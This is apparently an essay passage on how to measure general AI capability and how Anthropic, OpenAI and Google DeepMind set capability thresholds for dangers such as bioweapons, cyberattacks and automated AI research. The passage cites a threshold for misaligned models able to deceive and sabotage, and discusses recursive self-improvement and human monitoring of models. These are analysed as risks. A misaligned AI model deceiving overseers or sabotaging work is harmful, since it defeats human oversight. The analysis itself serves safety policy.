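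DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), was an attempt to fill that gap with ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

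Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that can't have been in its training data. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

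The framework does not add the ten results together. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. A system that scores above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Most adults would fail a standard that requires being above the median in all ten faculties. Suppose people's scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates 0.5. Each score can then be modeled as a separate random draw minus one draw shared by all ten. Someone is above the median on everything only if the shared draw is the lowest of the eleven, which happens to one person in eleven. If the faculties were unrelated, it would happen to one in 1,024. The standard may still be sensible for a machine that is supposed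 to do any person's thinking, but it requires more versatility than a typical person has.

So far DeepMind's framework is mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests cannot reliably measure the faculties. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced the framework and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they thought the gaps in testing were largest.

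Both teams started from research on people, but their lists differ. Only Hendrycks and colleagues make mathematics a full domain, and only DeepMind's team lists metacognition as a faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10% of the total, while DeepMind's team would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

### Weighting the abilities that hold a cluster together

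Reynolds objects that weighting abilities equally turns intelligence into a checklist. On Boyd's cluster account, a kind includes the mechanisms that keep its properties together. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to give more weight to the abilities that hold the cluster together, and to check that a system's abilities last.

The weight of domain i is

wᵢ = λg̃ᵢ + (1 − λ)s̃ᵢ,

where g̃ᵢ reflects how strongly the domain loads on g in people, and s̃ᵢ reflects a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it. Each set of values adds up to 1 across the ten domains. Reynolds keeps λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data always count for more than the judgement.

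Reynolds also gives a set of illustrative weights. The table applies them to an invented profile from the same paper.

| Domain | Score | Points at equal weights | Reynolds's weight | Points at Reynolds's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 80 | 8.0 | 13% | 10.4 |
| Reading and writing | 75 | 7.5 | 12% | 9.0 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 7.0 | 13% | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 85 | 8.5 | 14% | 11.9 |
| Working memory | 72 | 7.2 | 12% | 8.6 |
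| Storage | 45 | 4.5 | 7% | 3.2 |
| Retrieval | 50 | 5.0 | 7% | 3.5 |
| Vision | 68 | 6.8 | 8% | 5.4 |
| Hearing | 60 | 6.0 | 8% | 4.8 |
| Speed | 90 | 9.0 | 6% | 5.4 |
| Total | | 69.5 | 100% | 71.3 |

The totals differ by less than two points, and Reynolds considers equal weighting essentially harmless when the gap is under five. But the weight for storage is odd, because Reynolds argues that a system unable to retain anything new is "missing something constitutive", yet gives storage only 7%. That is less than under equal weighting and less than the weight for hearing, which the paper treats as peripheral. If this system lost its storage completely, its equal-weight total would fall to 65.0 and its total on Reynolds's weights only to 68.2. GPT-5, which scored zero for storage, would rise from 57% to about 64%.

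The problem probably comes from the human data. An ability's loading on g measures how closely differences in that ability correlate with differences in others. Nearly everyone can form lasting memories, so memory tests mostly compare people who have that ability, and the loadings can't show what would happen to someone without it.

In Reynolds's defence, storage and retrieval together get 14% of the weight, the same as reasoning, and the paper presents the weights only as a starting point. It also tests lasting memory separately.

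DeepMind's approach would make both totals irrelevant. If the scores in the table were percentiles in a human sample, storage, at 45, would be the only one below the median, and the system would fall short however well it did on everything else. Raising storage to 50 would bring the system to the median in every domain, though it would add only half a point to the equal-weight total, while raising speed from 90 to 100 would add a full point and still leave the system short.

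### Measuring whether abilities last

Reynolds's separate tests produce three indices, each from 0 to 1. The durable learning index measures how much a system retains of what evaluators teach it. They test the system immediately, then again after one, three and seven days, in new sessions without tools or notes. If it scores 0.8 at first and then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, it has retained 100%, 75% and 50%, which gives an index of 0.75. The error-decay index measures whether a system corrects its mistakes over several attempts. A system that steadily cuts its error rate from 80% to 20% scores 0.75, and one whose error rate sometimes rises along the way scores lower.

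The profile stability index measures whether a system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses when conditions change, for instance when evaluators rephrase the questions or remove a tool. For each change, evaluators correlate the ten original scores with the ten new ones. They then average the correlations to get r̄ and calculate (1 + r̄)/2. As Reynolds acknowledges, a system whose scores all fell by half would still get a perfect 1, so evaluators also have to report the fall in its average score.

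Reynolds combines the indices by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so a low value on one lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55 instead of 0.67.

The profile stability index has a worse flaw, which is that it only works for systems with uneven abilities. If a system scored exactly 100 in every domain, the correlation would be undefined. If its scores all lay between 98 and 100, small random changes could bring the correlation close to zero and the index close to 0.5. Even with perfect results on the other two indices, the system's combined stability would then be about 0.79. Reynolds suggests that regulators require more than 0.9 before designating a system as general-purpose, so a nearly perfect system could fail. Reynolds offers such cut-offs only as templates, but changing them would not fix the index.

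### Whether human categories fit machines

All three proposals assume that categories from human psychology are useful for classifying what machines can do. GPT-5's profile gives some reason to doubt this. The model got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, a combination that is very rare in people without a brain injury. This doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated across AI models, because GPT-4 also scored zero for storage, and a score that is the same for every model can't correlate with anything.

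There is better evidence that the same test can measure different abilities in people and in machines. Raven's matrices are a good test of reasoning in people partly because nearly everyone who takes them can see the patterns clearly. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images, and that with the text they beat most people. An engineer found that enlarging the grids in ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their logic, made models do much worse. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' remaining weakness was probably in perception, although some of the points the models lost because of it were in the reasoning domain.

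The same weakness can lower several scores at once. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, 8 of the 10 points for working memory require sound, images or a combination of formats. GPT-5 got both of the points for text and only 2 of the other 8. With the vision and hearing domains included, at least 28 of the 100 points depend on images or sound. A model that handled text perfectly but could not process images or sound would therefore lose points for working memory as well, even if it could remember long passages of text.

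Reynolds's tests also rely on the assumption that abilities may fade with time, as they can in people. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning and only 30% on similar problems a day later, a drop that could happen to a tired person. But Khoja and Hiscott describe current models as frozen after training, and a frozen model should do about equally well on both days if each test begins in a new session. Reynolds predicts that models that are poor at retaining what they learn will lose more of their reasoning ability over three days than models that are good at it. If frozen models lost none, that would count against the prediction, and Reynolds says the cluster account would then be wrong about how reasoning and lasting memory are related.

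Another of Reynolds's predictions is more promising. If lasting memory supports other abilities, better memory should improve a system's planning and sustained tool use more than its speed or its answers to one-off factual questions. Developers could test this by improving a model's memory and changing nothing else. A positive result would be direct evidence of a causal link between abilities, which none of the studies of benchmark scores provides.

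Burnell and colleagues anticipate many of these doubts. They call their taxonomy a practical framework and a starting point, and they think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for AI. They also expect AI systems to have abilities that people lack, such as taking in text directly rather than through sight or touch. The faculties DeepMind lists describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it.

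This is a good defence of the framework as a way to organise tests, but it gives little support for using the framework to predict performance on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues think a serious weakness in any faculty will probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do, but they say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice. Until then, a company should also test a system on the particular job it wants the system to do, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

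### Testing a model or a whole system

People use AI models through a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages the record of its work. Evaluators have to decide whether a profile describes the model alone or the model with its harness.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure what the model itself can do. They call workarounds that hide a weakness "capability contortions." One example is keeping weeks of notes in a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, because it can't store new memories. They take a similar view of looking facts up in a database to make up for unreliable recall.

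Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how a system's parts work, and evaluators may be unable to separate them. Testing the model alone would also be less informative about what users will get. But when the whole system is tested, a model seems to become more intelligent whenever someone improves its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system searches the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches and reveals little about its memory. Burnell and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, but they think the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

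As a compromise, Reynolds suggests running the tests with all the tools, with damaged tools and with none. Suppose two systems both score 80% on retrieval with all the tools. One falls to 70% with damaged tools and 65% with none, so the tools were adding to an ability it already had. The other falls to 45% and then 20%, so it relied mostly on the tools. Reynolds would score systems in the harsher conditions. This helps show how a system might fail, but it can be an unfair measure of ability. An accountant without ledgers would also do very badly, and few people would conclude that the accountant had never been competent.

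Recent results show that a model's score can depend heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter and a lower one in ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward notes it selected. The test cost $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness.

*PLE* (2026) tested most of its models in seven harnesses on the same 85 tasks. The choice of harness hardly mattered for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored between 47.3% and 50.6%, but Gemini 4 Argon ranged from 31.1% to 43.2%. Gemini scored higher than the older Claude Opus 5 in three of the seven harnesses and lower in the other four. In the Claude Code harness, Gemini scored 43.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 40.8%, while in OpenHands they scored 31.1% and 41.9%. Gemini's low score in OpenHands may only mean that it works badly with that harness, since its other six scores were all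 above 38%, but Claude Opus 5 also scored higher in three of those six.

A claim about AGI can also combine the achievements of different systems. In September 2026, soon after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but it shouldn't raise any score in Astra's profile.

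Whether to test a model alone or with tools depends on the purpose. Someone studying whether reasoning and memory belong together in AI models needs to know which part of a system provides each, so testing the model alone makes sense. Someone worried about cyberattacks needs to test the model with the best tools an attacker could get, because an attacker has no reason to work without them.

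## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

In the main safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each list particular dangers and set separate thresholds for them, rather than promising to tighten safeguards once they build an AGI. A model can cross one of these thresholds while falling well short of people at other things, and the companies don't have to decide first what AGI means.

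### Thresholds for separate dangers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage |
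| New kinds of chemical and biological weapon | A model that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon with effects at least as bad as COVID-19 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
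| Automated research in key fields | A model that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI |

The threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A company could cross the threshold without changing the model, for example by giving the model more control over how its successors are trained.

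The research threshold covers several fields, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. It considers AI research easier to assess than other research and probably best suited to current models. When Anthropic first added an AI research threshold in 2024, it suggested that a model crossing the threshold might give early warning that models could soon automate research in other fields. Inferring other abilities from this one is reasonable as long as models can automate AI research first. If someone trained a model specifically for weapons research, the warning might come too late.

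None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises Anthropic for leaving cyber risks out of its main threat models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does cover cyberattacks, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. Its 2025 version has two levels for each danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards even while developing it.

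OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started rewriting the framework in August, after Astra came close to that level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. Researchers first contain a new model in a sealed-off environment. Once staff begin to use it, they test its alignment and monitor it closely, and when the public can use it, they add protections against misuse. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next. These safeguards therefore depend on where a model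 is running as well as on the level it has reached.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also deals with each danger separately. It sets critical capability levels for areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. At these levels, a model without added safeguards could cause severe harm. Version 3.1 has a second set, called tracked capability levels.

### Anthropic's exception

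Anthropic's research threshold is partly about general capability. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five, or if it contributes to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

An acceleration counts as dramatic if it meets three conditions. Progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" must be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be twice the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen, without such help, over at least three generations of models. And it must be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably keep accelerating.

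In Anthropic's worked example, a company in an ordinary year trains its models with three times as much computing power as the year before, and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these amount to a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

This standard is demanding because, if computing power still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81). That equals three ordinary years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

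The clause also presupposes a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of progress. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after. The gains are 10 and then 20, so the pace of progress seems to have doubled. Another scale might rank the same three models in the same order but score them 100, 120 and 140. The gains are then equal, and progress has not accelerated. Temperature scales don't have this problem, because if one rise is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

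Anthropic has measured aggregate capabilities with its own version of the Epoch index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version combines internal and external benchmarks. Equal steps on such an index have a consistent meaning, because each point multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by the same amount. For example, the same increase could take a model from 27% to 50% on one benchmark and from 50% to 73% on another. But this follows from the index's formula and doesn't show that equal steps correspond to equal amounts of anything inside the models.

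The choice of benchmarks also affects whether a company crosses the threshold. Suppose progress triples in programming and mathematics and stays the same in three other areas. If all five areas count equally, the overall rate rises by a factor of (3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5, or 1.8, and the company has not crossed the threshold. If programming and mathematics make up 60% of the index, the factor is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.2, and the company has crossed it.

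OpenAI has used a similar test. Under the 2025 version of its framework, AI self-improvement would reach the Critical level with either a superhuman research agent or a generation of improvement, such as from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The second criterion also requires comparing the sizes of different improvements, although a "generation" is a much rougher unit than a point on an index.

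Neither company's approach requires general intelligence to be a single property. Anthropic is concerned that if AI speeds up AI research, all the other dangers could develop very quickly. It uses the total to watch for that, not to infer that a model has any particular dangerous ability. The total is useful as a warning only if the dangerous abilities rise along with it. If the acceleration were mostly in mathematics, the total might rise twice as fast while the risk from biological weapons barely changed.

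Anthropic intends the clause to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. That could be a natural threshold. Suppose each gain in capability enables a further gain k times as large. If k is 0.5, a gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. If k is 1 or more, the gains never shrink, and only an outside limit can stop them. The process changes at k = 1, much as a nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining at a certain point. But progress has already doubled when k is 0.5, so a doubled rate is a conventional proxy for the natural threshold. That may be why Anthropic also asks whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

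### Measuring the rate of progress

Anthropic has had to revise the clause repeatedly. In February 2026, it described the threshold as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) explained that some readers had taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities.

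The July revision also covered the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and would now have slowed to 5, but AI tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the two effects might keep cancelling out. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

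Measuring the rate has been just as difficult. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, the company found that its index was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. It concluded that AI was not responsible, partly because it had used staff interviews to trace the gains to particular advances by human researchers. It also estimated that productivity had improved about fourfold, and thought that doubling progress would take a much larger improvement.

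Another of Anthropic's reasons was that a model's score on the index reflects the work that went into building it, not what the model will contribute to the next one. This is a fair reason not to credit a new model with the acceleration that produced it. But the lag also makes the index a poor early warning, because by the time it shows that AI has doubled the pace, the models responsible have already been in use for some time.

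In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic again concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic had become less confident of this because models were beginning to reach the top of its most concrete tests. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

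METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also studied the company's progress up to October and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

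An estimate of 2 with a range from 1.3 to 3 can't settle whether the true figure is above or below 2. Settling it wouldn't matter much by itself, because the line at 2 is a convention, and nobody thinks that progress at 1.97 times the old pace is safe but progress at 2.03 times is not. Anthropic and METR could both accept that progress was fast and getting faster without knowing whether its pace had doubled.

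### One tripwire for every danger

An essentialist, who thinks one property explains all of a model's abilities, could replace the list of dangers with a single threshold for that property. A company would then strengthen every safeguard at once if its model crossed the threshold.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that could serve this purpose. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques for building AI models mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict. If a model gives the n pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

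(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing at random among four options each time.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal describes perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but did not say where it should be.

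OpenAI's own models provide a strong objection to using perplexity alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length, which perplexity doesn't capture. If OpenAI had set a threshold slightly beyond GPT-4's score, GPT-5.2 might not have crossed it.

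Perplexity also depends on how a model divides up text. Suppose one model splits a document into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 4. A second model gives the document the same probability but splits it into 80 longer pieces. Its perplexity is 4^(100/80), or about 5.7, though it predicts the document equally well. Developers could correct for this by calculating perplexity per character, but they would also have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI used its own code, which it could not realistically share with competitors.

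Even with a perfect measure of capability, a company would have to decide where to set the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A company that knew a model's score would still need to know whether models with that score can design a pathogen, and it can find that out only by testing some of them. Stopping to check the safeguards at each limit, as OpenAI proposes, reduces this problem, but the company would still need a separate test for each danger.

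A general score may be more useful for deciding which models need no further tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, starts with a general capability threshold, followed by more specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. This approach works even if general capability doesn't explain anything, as long as weak models are rarely dangerous. The strong correlations between benchmarks make that likely for ordinary models.

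General capability scores can be misleading for specialised models. An unreleased Anthropic system, called Model 2 in the company's August report, scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately gave Model 2 fewer general skills because of its purpose. If so, a general score would underestimate how much Model 2 could speed up AI research.

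### Separate thresholds with linked tests

On the cluster account, dangerous abilities often occur together, but any one can be missing or unusually strong. A cluster theorist would therefore keep a separate threshold for each danger. When a model crossed one threshold, the company would promptly test it against the others, but would strengthen only the safeguards that the results justified.

Astra's cyber ability, for example, is a reason to test it again for AI self-improvement, since both depend heavily on programming and on working for a long time without help. It is a weaker reason to expect skill with pathogens. Under a single tripwire, OpenAI would also have tightened its defences against biological weapons, regardless of the biology test results. That could be expensive, since Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August had a computing overhead of about 20%.

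Anthropic adopted a simple version of this approach in 2025, when it committed to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. In the same update, it dropped an earlier plan to define the next level's tests in advance, explaining that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A cluster theorist would expect this. If a single property drove all the dangerous abilities, models would tend to cross the thresholds in the same order, and grouping them into levels would make sense.

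The main objection is the amount of testing required. With five dangers there are 20 possible links from one to another, and with ten there are 90. A company could avoid choosing among these links by repeating every test whenever a model crossed any threshold, but thorough tests take time. Anthropic found in 2024 that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. It changed the interval to six months, though a large enough increase in effective computing power would also trigger a new round.

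Links can also break when developers change how they train their models. A cluster theorist can accept this and treat each link as a hypothesis, to be dropped or replaced when it fails to predict test results. Linked tests still don't protect against dangers that aren't on the list. A general score would be some help with those, at least as a reason to look for new dangers.

### Lines set by harm

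A conventionalist would have a company first decide how much harm it was unwilling to risk, then work out what a model would have to do to cause that harm, and set the threshold there. Since no threshold is uniquely correct on this view, the company should explain its choice and revise it openly when the reasons change. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) noted that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

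Much of Anthropic's policy already fits this description. Nobody discovered that the relevant specialists number in the hundreds rather than the thousands, or that replacing researchers becomes dangerous at five times their cost. Anthropic has also changed thresholds without discovering any mistake about its models' abilities. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. In 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, called for further tests rather than stronger safeguards.

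A threshold defined by harm can still be very hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that when Anthropic rewrote the policy that February, it said its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

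Anthropic's record of changes suggests two reasons for the ambiguity. Tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, so a model's results don't settle whether it has crossed a threshold. The thresholds also contain words such as "significantly" and "substantially", which reasonable people apply differently. Better tests would help with the first problem but not the second.

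Both companies now rely less on exactly where a threshold is set. Anthropic asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its models are safe, instead of attaching a fixed list of controls to each future capability level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly calls for structured safety documents before any large run of reinforcement learning continues. This approach suits capabilities that increase gradually, because developers can strengthen the argument as their models improve. But it also leaves more to judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

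The most serious objection to conventional thresholds is that the company setting them has an interest in where they fall. An AI company can release a model sooner, or spend less on safeguards, if the model stays below the threshold, whereas a hospital gains little by changing its definition of fever. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if its competitors don't.

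Anthropic's reason for moving away from hard commitments is that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the change to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might. That is true, and it confirms the objection, because a threshold can't restrain a company that can move it without consequences.

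One such drawback is publicity. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with a list of changes, and it let METR examine internal data and publish where METR disagreed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can therefore see that Anthropic moved the research threshold in July, a week before the date its August report covers, but they can't check how close its models were to either version of the threshold.

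## What a test result shows about untested abilities

A low general score can help a company decide which models can skip expensive tests for dangerous abilities. METR's template for less advanced developers uses a general score this way. The cutoff depends on how closely the dangerous ability follows the general score and how much risk of missing a dangerous model people will accept.

### How low is low enough

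Let G be a model's general score and D its level of some dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens. Measure both in standard deviations from the average model, and suppose that danger begins at D = 2. Suppose also that G and D are jointly normal with correlation r, so that each follows a bell curve and D still follows one among models with the same G. Models with a general score of g then have dangerous abilities that average rg, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance that such a model is over the line is

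Pr(D > 2 | G = g) = 1 − Φ((2 − rg)/√(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

If r is 0.8, models with a general score of 1.5 have dangerous abilities that average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The line at 2 is 1.33 standard deviations above that average, so about 9% of these models are over it. To find the highest general score that keeps the chance down to a chosen level, solve for g:

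g = (2 − z√(1 − r²))/r,

where z is 2.33 for a chance of 1% and 3.09 for a chance of 0.1%.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger at a general score of 1.5 | 9% | 3% |
| Cut-off for a 1% chance | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| Share of models above that cut-off | 23% | 9% |
| Cut-off for a 0.1% chance | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| Share of models above that cut-off | 43% | 14% |

The lower correlation is close to 0.79, the average Zhu found between pairs of benchmarks. An index built from many benchmarks should predict better than a single benchmark. But none of Zhu's twelve benchmarks tested skill at cyberattacks or weapons design, so the correlation with those abilities could be lower.

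At r = 0.8, the 1% cut-off would send 23% of models for full testing, although only 2.3% are dangerous. It would still miss about 4% of the dangerous models, which might be acceptable if they could cause only modest harm, but not if they could start a pandemic.

Even a rough direct test can make up for a weak correlation. Suppose evaluators add a quick test of D whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. If a model with a general score of 1.5 gets 1.2 on this test, as the index predicts, the chance of danger falls from 9% to 3%, as low as it would be without the test if r were 0.95. If the model gets 2 instead, the chance rises to 17%.

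The index is least helpful for the most advanced models. If the standard deviation of their general scores is only 0.3 times that of all models, a correlation of 0.8 across the whole range falls to 0.37 among them. Two leading models with equal general scores could easily be on opposite sides of the danger threshold. A new model may score above nearly everything in the original sample, and at a general score of 2.5 the chance of being over the threshold is 50%.

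The bell curve assumption could also be wrong. If the gaps between models' actual and predicted dangerous abilities had the same standard deviation but heavier tails, like Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance of danger at the cut-off of 0.75 would rise only from 1% to 1.4%. For a below-average model at −0.5, it would rise from about 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 320.

Deliberate specialisation is a more serious problem, because the formula treats each new model as a random draw from the same population. It gives a model with a general score of 0.5 only a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. But a developer could make that model dangerous by training it intensively on pathogen design, without raising its general score much.

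### Programming and hacking in the Kimi models

A model's dangerous abilities can differ greatly from what its general scores suggest. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the model came close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking and mathematics.

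*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the hacking results from British and American government testers. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best models. A general score would therefore have made K3 look more dangerous than it was.

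Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that its hacking ability rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general programming tasks.

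Moonshot then gave models the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and allowed them three attempts to exploit it. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The released version therefore kept 47.7 points of the 57.2-point improvement over K3. This suggests that much of hacking ability comes from general programming skill, although security knowledge scattered through ordinary code could also explain part of it.

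A company that watched only general programming scores could have missed the large rise in its model's hacking ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on an in-house test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.2. On the hacking test, the odds rose more than eightfold, even with the security material removed. The two tests may not be equally sensitive to the same improvement.

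### Freelance projects and task lengths

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work, such as designing a building or editing a video. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, human reviewers compare each result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared in 2025.

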